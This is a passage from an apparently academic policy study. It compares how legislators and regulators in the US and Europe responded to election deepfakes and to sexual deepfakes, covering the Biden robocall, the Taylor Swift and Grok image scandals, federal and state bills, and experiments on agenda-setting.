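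Schiff described a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, a forged conversation between two world leaders, and a troll farm producing false news stories. He did not mention sexual deepfakes, but one of his witnesses, the law professor Danielle Citron, began the section on threats in her *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2019) with them and discussed elections later. She described the attacks on the journalist Rana Ayyub and the case of Noelle Martin, an Australian. Strangers had put Martin's face into pornography and posted it with her home address and phone number, and the police had told her that they could do nothing. CNN's account of Citron's testimony began instead with her hypothetical example of a fake video that ruins a company's share offering.

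So the committee emphasized elections even though it knew about the other harm. A simple explanation is that an intelligence committee oversees spy agencies and therefore looks for foreign adversaries. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's view that the venue affects how people see an issue. When a House subcommittee on technology took up deepfakes in November 2023, the law professor Spencer Overton told it about both pornographic and election deepfakes, according to Tech Policy Press. In March 2024, the same subcommittee held a hearing titled "Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes". It received the *Written Statement of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (2024), from the president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, and heard from the mother of a girl at a New Jersey school where pupils had made fake nudes.

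The other federal proposals of 2019 also tended to focus on politics and national security. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act the day before Schiff's hearing. It would have required people who made deepfakes to add a watermark and a disclaimer, with up to five years in prison for knowingly failing to do so. The bill also covered fakes meant to humiliate someone (Malwarebytes, *Deepfakes laws and proposals flood US*), but Clarke said the aim was to prevent "election interference from both foreign and domestic players" (Frost, *Clarke introduces bill to combat high-tech altered videos*, 2019). It died in committee (LegiScan, *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act*, 2019). Later that month, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives proposed the Deepfakes Report Act, which asked the Department of Homeland Security for regular reports (WilmerHale,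 *Bipartisan Group of Legislators Unveils Bill to Address Threat of "Deepfake" Videos*, 2019).

The annual defence act, which President Trump signed on 20 December 2019, required intelligence officials to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes and to tell Congress about any aimed at American elections. It also created a prize for research on detection, but placed no duties on the people who make or publish deepfakes. A lawyer quoted in Malwarebytes' *Rules on deepfakes take hold in the US* called these provisions the first federal legislation on deepfakes in the world.

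California treated political and sexual deepfakes more evenly. On 3 October 2019, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills by the legislator Marc Berman. AB 730 banned the malicious distribution of deceptive recordings or images of a candidate in the 60 days before an election, unless they carried a label. AB 602 let people sue anyone who made and disclosed a sexual deepfake of them, or who knowingly shared one someone else had made. Both laws relied on private lawsuits.

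The election law was less secure than AB 602 at first. It was due to expire in 2023, though legislators later extended it, and the American Civil Liberties Union of California had asked Newsom to veto it. AB 602 had no expiry date and had the support of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, whose members included likely targets. So a powerful organisation in California was already working on sexual deepfakes in 2019, although Carpenter's work on advocacy groups suggested that established advocates would take up election deepfakes first.

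Axios reported in July 2019 that a New York bill against using people's digital likenesses without consent had stalled for more than a year because film studios thought it was too broad.

### January 2024

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received the call with Biden's cloned voice. Three days later, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift began to spread on X. The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* reports that one of them had 47 million views before X suspended the account that posted it. Each case involved one of the most famous people in the country and alarmed the press, but the official responses were very different.

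| Date | Fake Biden calls | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2024 | New Hampshire's attorney general announces an investigation | |
| 26 January | | The White House calls the Swift images alarming and asks Congress to act |
| 30 January | | Senators introduce the DEFIANCE Act |
| 6 February | State and federal officials order companies that carried the calls to stop | |
| 8 February | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules that cloned voices count as "artificial" | |
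| 23 May | New Hampshire announces criminal charges; the FCC proposes a $6 million fine | |
| 18 June | | Senators introduce the Take It Down Act |
| 23 July | | The Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act, which later expires in the House |
| 26 September | The FCC confirms the fine | |
| 19 May 2025 | | The Take It Down Act becomes law |
| 13 June 2025 | A jury acquits the man behind the calls | |

The FCC issued its ruling 18 days after the calls, while the Take It Down Act became law almost 16 months after the Swift images spread. Judging by these dates alone, Washington seems to have cared far more about the impersonation of a president than about fake nudes.

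But the FCC could act under an existing law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already prohibited many calls that used an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, and Congress had put the FCC in charge of applying it. The commissioners only had to decide that a voice cloned with AI was artificial, and they did so unanimously. Their ruling also covered calls unrelated to elections, such as those from scammers who cloned the voice of a grandchild. The $6 million fine relied on another existing law, against falsifying caller ID, because the political consultant behind the calls, Steve Kramer, had made them appear to come from a local Democrat's phone number.

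No federal agency had similar power over a forged image on a social network. The White House could ask Congress and the platforms to act, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days, but a federal duty to remove such images required a statute. The Take It Down Act eventually created that duty and gave the Federal Trade Commission authority to enforce it.

Officials did not move as quickly on deepfakes in televised political ads, which suggests that the FCC's earlier response depended partly on its existing power and not just on the priority given to elections. In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose AI content in political ads, but it never adopted the rule. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write a new rule on deepfakes and said that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied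 whatever technology a campaign used. A Senate committee approved bills on AI in elections in May 2024, but neither chamber passed them.

Existing legal powers therefore seem to explain nearly all of the lead that election deepfakes had in early 2024. Where both kinds needed a new federal statute, Congress passed one only for sexual deepfakes.

But the FCC's authority was not quite enough on its own. The agency had the same authority throughout 2023, when criminals were already using cloned voices for fraud, yet it only opened an inquiry that November. The inquiry helped it act faster later, but the robocall imitating President Biden probably prompted the final decision. These two events alone can't show how quickly the FCC would have acted if the victims had been unknown.

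The speed of the response also did not predict the outcome. New Hampshire's prosecutors had strong evidence that Kramer arranged the calls, and he admitted it, but the jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

### School cases and the Take It Down Act

The movement for a federal law predated the Swift images. Representative Joe Morelle of New York had introduced a bill against sexual deepfakes in May 2023, and two school cases that October involved victims who were willing to speak publicly.

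At Westfield High School in New Jersey, pupils used AI to make naked images of more than 30 girls, according to Public Citizen. Francesca Mani, who was 14, and her mother Dorota began to campaign for new laws. In Texas, a classmate made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, also 14. Berry spent eight and a half months trying to get the images off Snapchat, according to *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), a report from the advocacy site YAC News.

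Berry took the problem to her senator, Ted Cruz, who introduced the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. The Act's 48-hour removal deadline directly addresses Berry's experience. Kingdon's theory describes this kind of match between a victim's story and a ready remedy, though the remedy was new to federal law on intimate images.

The bill's passage depended on more than its merits. The Senate passed it on 3 December 2024, and congressional leaders added it to a large spending package. The package collapsed later that month after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, and the bill expired. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025. Melania Trump, the first lady, then publicly supported it and held an event at the Capitol in March with Berry and Mani. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

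Meta, Google and Snap, among others, supported the Act's duty to remove images, although Wilson's theory implied that companies would fight such a duty. Large platforms already had staff and software for removing content, so the duty cost them less than it would have cost a small rival. The Act also protects platforms from liability for removing material in good faith. The organised criticism came mainly from civil liberties groups. Franks's organisation, which had campaigned for years to make the abuse a crime, warned that people could misuse the removal process to take down lawful material.

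Single cases also prompted state legislators to act. Sharon Negele, a Republican legislator in Indiana, told The Markup that she had acted after hearing that pupils had spread deepfakes of their high school teacher. She was surprised to learn that prosecutors could not charge them under the state's law on intimate images. Her bill was already before the legislature when the Swift images appeared. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a "flurry" of state and federal bills after the Swift and Westfield scandals, but some, like Negele's, had an earlier and more local cause. After the images spread at Westfield, New Jersey took about a year and a half to make the abuse a specific crime.

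The lawyer Carrie Goldberg, who has represented victims of intimate image abuse for more than a decade, gave The Markup another reason for the quick response. When legislators first debated "revenge porn", many people blamed the victims for taking or sharing the pictures. With deepfakes, Goldberg said, "the only thing they did was have a body." This is one lawyer's impression, but it supports Schneider and Ingram's claim that a group's image affects how officials treat it.

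The campaigns have left gaps in the law. YAC News describes the case of Molly Kelley, a Minnesota law student who learned that a family friend had made sexual deepfakes of her and about 80 other women. As far as she knew, he had broken no law. Minnesota's 2023 law punishes people who share such images, so someone who makes them without sharing them can avoid punishment under it.

### The DEFIANCE Act

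The first Senate bill to follow the Swift images has had much less success than the Take It Down Act. Under the DEFIANCE Act, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake, asked for and received one, or held one intending to share it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim would have ten years to sue, and labeling the image as fake would not protect the defendant. The bill's sponsors had a model to copy, because in 2022 Congress created a federal right to sue over real intimate images, which the bill extends to deepfakes.

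Robertson (2024), a journalist at The Verge, wrote that the bill faced "an uphill battle", and that has been true so far. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming objected in June 2024 that platforms that tried in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The Senate passed the bill the next month, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed a new version by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026. As of 2 December 2026, the House had still not voted on it. If the House doesn't vote by 3 January 2027, the bill will expire.

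Some of the bill's supporters blame party rivalry for the delay. Its lead sponsor in the House is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who may run for president in 2028. Four people who worked on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were blocking it to deny her a victory, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026) reports that Ocasio-Cortez has said much the same. They all want the bill to pass, and most were anonymous, so their account is far from neutral. But Laurel Lee, the Republican who leads the bill with Ocasio-Cortez, also expressed "growing concern" about the delay and said the sponsor's identity should not prevent a vote. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill very important but gave no date for considering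 it.

Comparing the two bills makes the partisan explanation more plausible. The House approved the Take It Down Act almost unanimously, so its members are not indifferent to sexual deepfakes. That act placed a duty on companies, whereas the DEFIANCE Act is aimed mainly at individuals and has OpenAI's endorsement. The DEFIANCE Act also has Republican supporters, and Ocasio-Cortez credited the late Senator Lindsey Graham with winning them over (Cirrone, 2026, *AOC offers rare praise to late Sen Graham*). The most obvious difference is who would get the credit. House leaders may also feel that Congress has already dealt with the subject, or share Lummis's worry about lawsuits, but they haven't said so publicly.

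Semblen looked for public statements on the bill by all 533 serving members of Congress and found eight in favour and none against. The count of supporters is low because Semblen counts quoted words and not sponsorship; the bill has nearly 60 co-sponsors in the House. Yet even with no declared opponent, the bill has waited almost 11 months for a vote. This is what Bachrach and Baratz meant by power that keeps an issue from coming up at all.

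Paris Hilton, the media personality, returned to the Capitol on 17 November 2026 to push for a House vote on the bill, after an earlier appearance there in January (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). She said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her existed online. Her visit brought the bill back into the news, but the House had still not voted two weeks later.

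### Grok and the European ban

At the turn of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok would undress women in photographs if asked in a public reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images within weeks, including 23,000 of children (cited in Shultz, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, 2026). "Sexualised" covers more than nudity, but even a tenth of the estimated total would far exceed the fewer than 15,000 deepfake videos that Deeptrace counted in 2019.

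This scandal is a second test of whether regulators respond quickly because they already have the power to act. European regulators already had authority over large platforms. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Both acted within about four weeks of the first widespread complaints, about as quickly as the FCC did in 2024, but this time over sexual images. Opening an investigation is a weaker step than issuing a ruling, but the speed makes it harder to argue that officials act quickly only when elections are at stake.

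The US Senate voted on the DEFIANCE Act for the second time while the scandal was in the news. The British Parliament had voted the year before to make creating sexual deepfakes an offence, and ministers now promised to bring that offence into force. Both texts were written before the scandal, as Kingdon would expect.

The European Union went further. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant largely to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act. After the Grok scandal, negotiators added a ban on undressing or "nudification" apps. They agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, according to Euronews' *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?*, and it has applied since 2 December. Because the package was already going through the legislative process, supporters of a ban didn't need a separate law, which would probably have taken years.

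The ban also differs from most earlier laws in targeting the tools. Earlier scandals usually involved an anonymous culprit and a software company that could blame its customers. Grok's images came from X's own chatbot, on X's network, where anyone could see it produce them. The company therefore had trouble presenting the harm as unintended, which Stone calls a story of inadvertence. It is too early to know whether the ban will reduce the abuse, especially since people can run many image tools on their own computers.

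Tech Policy Press reports that European regulators and politicians have hardly discussed one group of victims, the sex workers whose videos AI developers copy without permission. Many sexual deepfakes use these women's bodies, and the women lose control of the material they earn a living from.

### Lawmakers as targets

Sexual deepfakes target politicians just as election deepfakes do, which weakens the popular explanation that elections got early emphasis because politicians protect themselves. Election deepfakes do threaten politicians' jobs, and state legislators have passed laws against them by huge majorities.

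In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation, published *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*. It had used a custom search engine to look for every member's name and nicknames on 11 well-known deepfake sites. It found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual images depicting 26 members, including 25 women, or about one in six congresswomen. Women were 70 times as likely as men to be targets, and younger members were more likely targets than older ones. Party made no difference. Several mentions can refer to the same image, so the figure of 35,000 exaggerates the amount of material.

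After the researchers notified the members' offices, most of the images disappeared from the sites. The Markup reported that the researchers could not explain why, but said an ordinary woman who asked for removal would be very unlikely to get such a fast response. Members of Congress may therefore experience a milder form of the problem than their constituents.

Hilton's team reported a much higher figure in November 2026, saying that 83 of the 156 women it counted in Congress had sexual deepfakes online. YAC News presents this as more than a tripling since 2024, but the two teams may have searched different sites in different ways, so the difference doesn't establish a trend.

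Shultz's study of Europe, published in September 2026, is the largest of its kind. Over five days in July, Shultz searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked images or covert photographs. The search found 138 women and nine men. Shultz reports this as one in 14 women and one in 500 men, though the totals imply about one in 440 men. After adjustment for age, seniority, political leaning and other factors, the odds of appearing on the sites were 33 times as high for women as for men. Female ministers and party leaders were more exposed than other women in parliament.

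Not all of the 147 politicians appeared in sexual deepfakes, because Shultz also counted pages that put a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to an undressing app, and search results for pages that no longer existed. Eight of the nine men appeared only in these leftover search results. To check for false matches, Shultz ran 100 invented names through the same search and got seven hits, all for names that happened to match those of real adult performers.

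These figures suggest that sexual deepfakes may have been neglected because they seldom affect male politicians, who hold most seats. That explanation is harder to dismiss than the broader one, that they don't affect politicians at all, which the figures weaken. An election deepfake could hurt any candidate. If legislators responded only to personal risk, most would care only about election deepfakes, and a minority would care about both kinds.

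The record in Congress doesn't fit very well with the idea that lawmakers act on harms that could affect them. By the time the American Sunlight Project published its findings, the Senate had already passed both bills on sexual deepfakes, and the chief sponsors of both were men. Nina Jankowicz, who co-wrote the study and had been a target herself, hoped the results would push members to act, but within weeks the House let both bills expire. Two years later, the DEFIANCE Act still didn't get a vote after news that more than half of congresswomen might be affected. Congress has also passed nothing to restrict deepfakes in election campaigns, even though most members face re-election and the threat of deepfakes in their own races.

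Personal experience may still affect who takes the lead. Ocasio-Cortez has described coming across a sexual deepfake of herself. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the Take It Down Act himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. More often, sponsors talked about families. Negele said she had thought, as a mother and grandmother, about what could happen to her own family, and Hilton asked House leaders to think of their daughters, wives and sisters. Concern for family would lead legislators to focus on sexual deepfakes, especially cases involving schoolgirls, even if they faced no threat themselves.

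### One sponsor, two bills in Michigan

In Michigan, the same legislator led on both political and sexual deepfakes, which removes some of the differences that complicate other comparisons. In the autumn of 2023, Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat who chaired the state House's elections committee, sponsored a legislative package that required disclaimers on political deepfakes, and it became law that November. By February 2024, she had turned to sexual deepfakes, according to Axios' *Author of Michigan's deepfake bill wants to also ban AI porn* (2024).

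The second effort took far longer. Tsernoglou and a Republican, Matthew Bierlein, sponsored two bills that passed the House in 2024. Public Citizen's announcement of the vote cited the girls at Westfield, 600 miles away, rather than a case in Michigan. The bills never reached the governor that session (EUP News, 2025). The sponsors had to start again, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the new bills on 26 August 2025, according to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*.

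Michigan passed a law on election deepfakes within weeks but took about a year and a half to pass one on sexual deepfakes. One would expect this gap if legislators put their own interests first. Another possible reason is that the 2024 presidential primary gave the election bills a deadline, while the sexual deepfake bills had none. The elections committee was also a natural place for Tsernoglou to begin. She told Valeski, a Michigan reporter, that she chose the two subjects because they were "two of the most harmful misuses" of AI, and that a general law on AI would have taken too long.

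Her work on election deepfakes seems to have led her to work on the other kind. Both involved the same technology and many of the same colleagues, and she already had some practice in writing definitions. Hilgartner and Bosk described problems as competing for limited space, but a legislator who has learned about one AI harm may find the next one easier to take up.

### Exposure in countries with and without laws

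Shultz also compared parliaments by national law and found that politicians in countries with specific laws on deepfakes were no less exposed than those in other countries. An earlier post by Shultz, also titled *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, used preliminary data on about 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies and reported that legislators appeared less often where explicit laws existed. The later study deserves more weight because it covered more countries and 160 websites instead of about two dozen, but the conflicting results are a reason not to draw firm conclusions from either.

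Shultz blames poor enforcement rather than the laws themselves. Italy's offence, created in October 2025, takes effect only if the victim complains, and it applies to the person who spread the image, not to the tool or the website. It was also only nine months old when Shultz ran the search. Countries with a worse problem may pass laws sooner, which would hide any benefit from the law. Italian law also has little hold over a website run from another continent, even though anyone in Italy can open it.

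Seizing the websites had a clearer effect. Shortly before Shultz published the study, the Manhattan District Attorney seized eight of the domains, which immediately ended the exposure of 19 of the European politicians. But more than a month after an earlier seizure of another large site, Shultz could still find 47 records from it through Google.

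## Experiments and surveys on legislators, journalists and the public

When officials act after a scandal, the timing can suggest that the scandal was the cause, but they might have acted anyway. Experiments provide better evidence of cause because researchers give different information to randomly chosen groups and compare what happens. Sometimes an unrelated event, such as a sports tournament, allows a similar comparison. Few of these studies concern deepfakes, so most of the evidence here is about foreign disasters, charity appeals and AI policy in general.

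### Crowded news and disaster relief

Severe problems tend to get both news coverage and government action, so finding the two together doesn't show that one causes the other. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) avoided this problem in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, a study of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first American agency to respond, sent relief to 19 percent of the disasters. The evening news on the main American television networks covered about 10 percent of them.

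The paper opens with the example of two storms in India. The first killed 250 people when there was little other news. The networks covered it, and the American ambassador soon declared a disaster, which released aid. The second killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a pupil shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no American relief.

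Two storms are weak evidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg looked for events that compete for airtime but are unrelated to the need for relief abroad. They used the Olympic Games and a measure of how crowded the news was, based on the minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. Disasters were no less severe at busy times, but they were less likely to get coverage or relief. The Olympics reduced the chance of coverage by about 5 percentage points and the chance of relief by about 6. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. A disaster when the news was most crowded needed nearly six times as many deaths to have the same chance as one when the news was least crowded.

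On average, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that the networks would cover only when there was little other news, the estimated increase is about 70 points, but the margin of error is wide enough to include 20. Coverage made no difference for the largest catastrophes, which were certain to get relief.

Big events might distract officials as well as reporters, so Eisensee and Strömberg repeated their analysis without the four summer Olympics that had caused political disputes (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984). The effect on relief was just as strong. They could not establish why officials respond to coverage. Viewers may lobby for help, or officials may want the credit for giving it.

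The same data show which types of disaster the networks preferred to cover. For each type, the table gives the number of deaths that would make coverage as likely as for a volcanic disaster with one death, given the same country, number of people affected and time of year.

| Type of disaster | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|
| Volcano | 1 |
| Earthquake | 2 |
| Fire | 12 |
| Storm | 280 |
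| Flood | 674 |
| Landslide | 882 |
| Epidemic | 1,696 |
| Drought | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 38,920 |

The paper's introduction mistakenly applies a rounded version of the last figure, 40,000, to droughts. The figure is also much less certain than it looks. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a volcano was 64 percentage points more likely to make the news than a food shortage with the same toll, then calculated how many times as many deaths the food shortage would need to close the gap. Each tenfold increase in deaths adds only about 14 points to the chance of coverage, so a small error in the gap greatly changes the ratio. If the gap were 54 points, the ratio would be about 7,500. The data also included only 38 food shortages. The broad ranking, with sudden and visible disasters far ahead of slow ones, is more trustworthy than any single ratio.

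More recent coverage has a similar slant. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Coverage also rose strongly with the number of deaths.

These results support Birkland's emphasis on sudden events and Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that news outlets have limited room. Sexual deepfake abuse resembles a drought in that its harm builds up over many separate cases with no single date. But the networks were also somewhat more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days, which the idea of competition does not predict. Coverage of one story can evidently increase coverage of similar ones, which may be why Swiss coverage of both kinds of deepfake rose together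 in 2023.

The study is a weaker guide to lawmaking. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 without asking Congress. Similarly, the Federal Communications Commission could act on the fake Biden calls under an existing statute. A new law needs a majority, which one evening's news is less likely to produce.

### One victim or many

Campaigners against sexual deepfakes have often relied on the story of one person, such as Elliston Berry, the Texas schoolgirl whose case led to the Take It Down Act. People tend to help one identified person more readily than a large anonymous group, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In the best-known test, *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave participants $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali,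 gave an average of $2.38, compared with $1.14 from people who read statistics about millions of hungry people. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average gift to $1.43.

Later research has found a much weaker effect, or none. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled the results of earlier experiments and found a very small average correlation (0.05) between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. The effect was larger when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the original study with 1,004 participants and found no effect.

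The success of the Take It Down Act therefore shouldn't be explained by a general rule that people always respond more to one identifiable person than to statistics. Still, the experiments mostly measured small acts of generosity by members of the public. Berry's story also pointed a senator to a specific remedy, and donation experiments don't test that kind of effect.

### Emails to state legislators

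*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports a large experiment that tested stories about AI policy on legislators. In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. The messages told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had one version that stressed economic and technological competition and another that stressed ethical and social effects.

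One story was about competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match. All the emails invited legislators to an online seminar that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked the link to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the seminar.

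Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with the story. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information. The ethical emails drew as much engagement as the economic ones, whichever party the legislator belonged to. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did states with less experience of AI legislation.

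Because the emails were randomly assigned, the differences can safely be attributed to their content. The clicks themselves are harder to interpret, because clicking takes only a few seconds, an aide may be the one who does it, and an office that opens a fact sheet may never do anything about AI. The control version was also easy to outperform, since an email about an organisation gives a busy reader little reason to click. The experiment therefore shows that substantive content attracts more interest than an organisation's description of itself, but because every email was about AI, it doesn't show that a story can get AI onto a legislature's agenda ahead of housing or schools.

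The result is mixed for Stone's theory. She argued that stories with a victim and an identifiable error have an advantage over complicated explanations. Such a story did attract attention here, but neutral facts did about as well. One possible reason is that legislators in 2021 knew little about AI and wanted any clear introduction. The emails also left out influences that may matter more, such as public concern about a problem and attention to it from rival parties. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* (Senninger and Seeberg, 2024) lists both among four kinds of information considered important in earlier research.

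Other researchers have measured actions closer to lawmaking. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used field experiments to study how staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion affect legislators' positions. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Zelizer described briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills, with the information each member received assigned at random. Legislators took cues from their best-informed colleagues, so a briefing could influence people who never heard it. A similar experiment on deepfake bills would be far more informative than counting clicks, but few legislatures are likely to allow one.

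### How people judge the two kinds of deepfake

Surveys suggest that the early emphasis on election deepfakes did not follow public opinion, since people did not regard them as worse than pornographic ones. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to judge descriptions of deepfake videos. Participants considered pornographic deepfakes made without consent extremely harmful, and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for their makers. Labelling the video as fake did not make it seem less wrong.

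Participants judged non-sexual deepfakes more leniently than deepfake pornography. They considered a non-sexual video much less wrong if it carried a label, or if it did not show inherently damaging conduct such as illegal drug use. In a follow-up study, participants considered making and sharing deepfake pornography as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

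Newer surveys show that people object to sexual deepfakes. Umbach and colleagues surveyed people in ten countries about their attitudes and whether they had been victims. Respondents considered the abuse harmful, even though many knew little about it. Brigham and colleagues (2024) asked 315 Americans how they would feel about deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed making such images without consent, and opposed sharing them even more, especially if the images were sexual. Some were more tolerant of looking for them, which could partly explain why most countries punish making or sharing the images but not viewing them.

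Public judgement in these surveys matches the laws more closely than it matches news coverage. Legislators have mostly allowed election deepfakes if they are labelled, but not sexual ones, even with a label. Kugler and Pace's participants made much the same distinction in a study published before most of the laws existed. Legislators weren't necessarily following opinion polls, since they and the public may simply share a view of consent. This is what Kingdon meant by saying that successful proposals fit widely held values.

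The surveys measure how bad people think an act is, which is different from how much they worry about it. A person can think that a forged nude is worse than a forged speech and still fear the speech more, because it might affect a whole country. The high level of worry in the British survey *Behind the Deepfake* suggests that the public shared the press's concern about politics. Years of alarming coverage may have helped create that concern, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether it did. A survey that made people divide a fixed budget between the two problems would better test their priorities.

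### Fear of extinction and concern about present harms

Some critics say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested a version of this claim with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

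One group of participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

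Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, it also made them rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points, but the third experiment did not clearly confirm this. Regardless of what they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of both about equally.

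One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the study's many comparisons. The third and largest experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The second experiment's result was therefore probably due to chance, although a very small effect remains possible.

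These experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening news about the future makes people care less about the present. But people who rate two dangers on separate scales can give both a high score, while a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Hilgartner and Bosk's theory is about competition between problems in places like that committee, so the experiments don't contradict it.

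People also often worry that officials will be distracted. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a British House of Lords committee that considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Testing for distraction in institutions would require records of how officials used their time and money, or an experiment that made them choose between issues.

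The experiments have two other limits. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is little exposure compared with years of coverage. The experiments also treated present harms as one group, so they can't show whether one present harm draws attention away from another, as election deepfakes might from sexual ones.

### Whether the public leads Congress

Public concern affects policy only if officials respond to it. Daniel Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter posts that used the hashtag "#AI" with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. The study sorted the posts and articles by whether they discussed innovation, ethics or international competition, then looked for patterns in whether one group's use of these themes followed another's.

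A large increase in public posts (one standard deviation) went with a 22 percent increase in posts by Congress that week, which is only one or two extra posts. Congress had much less apparent influence on the public, about 2 percent. More coverage in the *New York Times* went with a 13 percent increase in posts by Congress. A second method measured effects over the following weeks and also suggested that the public led Congress on AI in general.

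On ethics, however, the public did not clearly lead Congress. The estimated effect was 13 percent and could easily have been chance, while the effect for innovation was 20 percent and statistically significant. Yet the share of AI posts by members of Congress that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half during these three years, so something other than this part of the public must have prompted them. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, concluded that experts still largely drove the AI agenda and that official interest in ethics was partly superficial.

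"The public" here means people who used a particular hashtag, many of them probably enthusiasts or people in the industry. Only about 5 percent of their posts mentioned ethics. Parents worried about fake nudes at a school would rarely have written "#AI". Members of Congress also wrote so few posts on ethics, about three a week, that the study could have missed a real influence. Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, because an outside event could have influenced both groups at once. The study period also ended before most people had used a chatbot.

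In Kingdon's theory, the national mood helps set the agenda, and the general result is consistent with that. The result on ethics better fits Kingdon's policy stream, in which specialists develop ideas before the public asks for them.

### How AI issues become partisan

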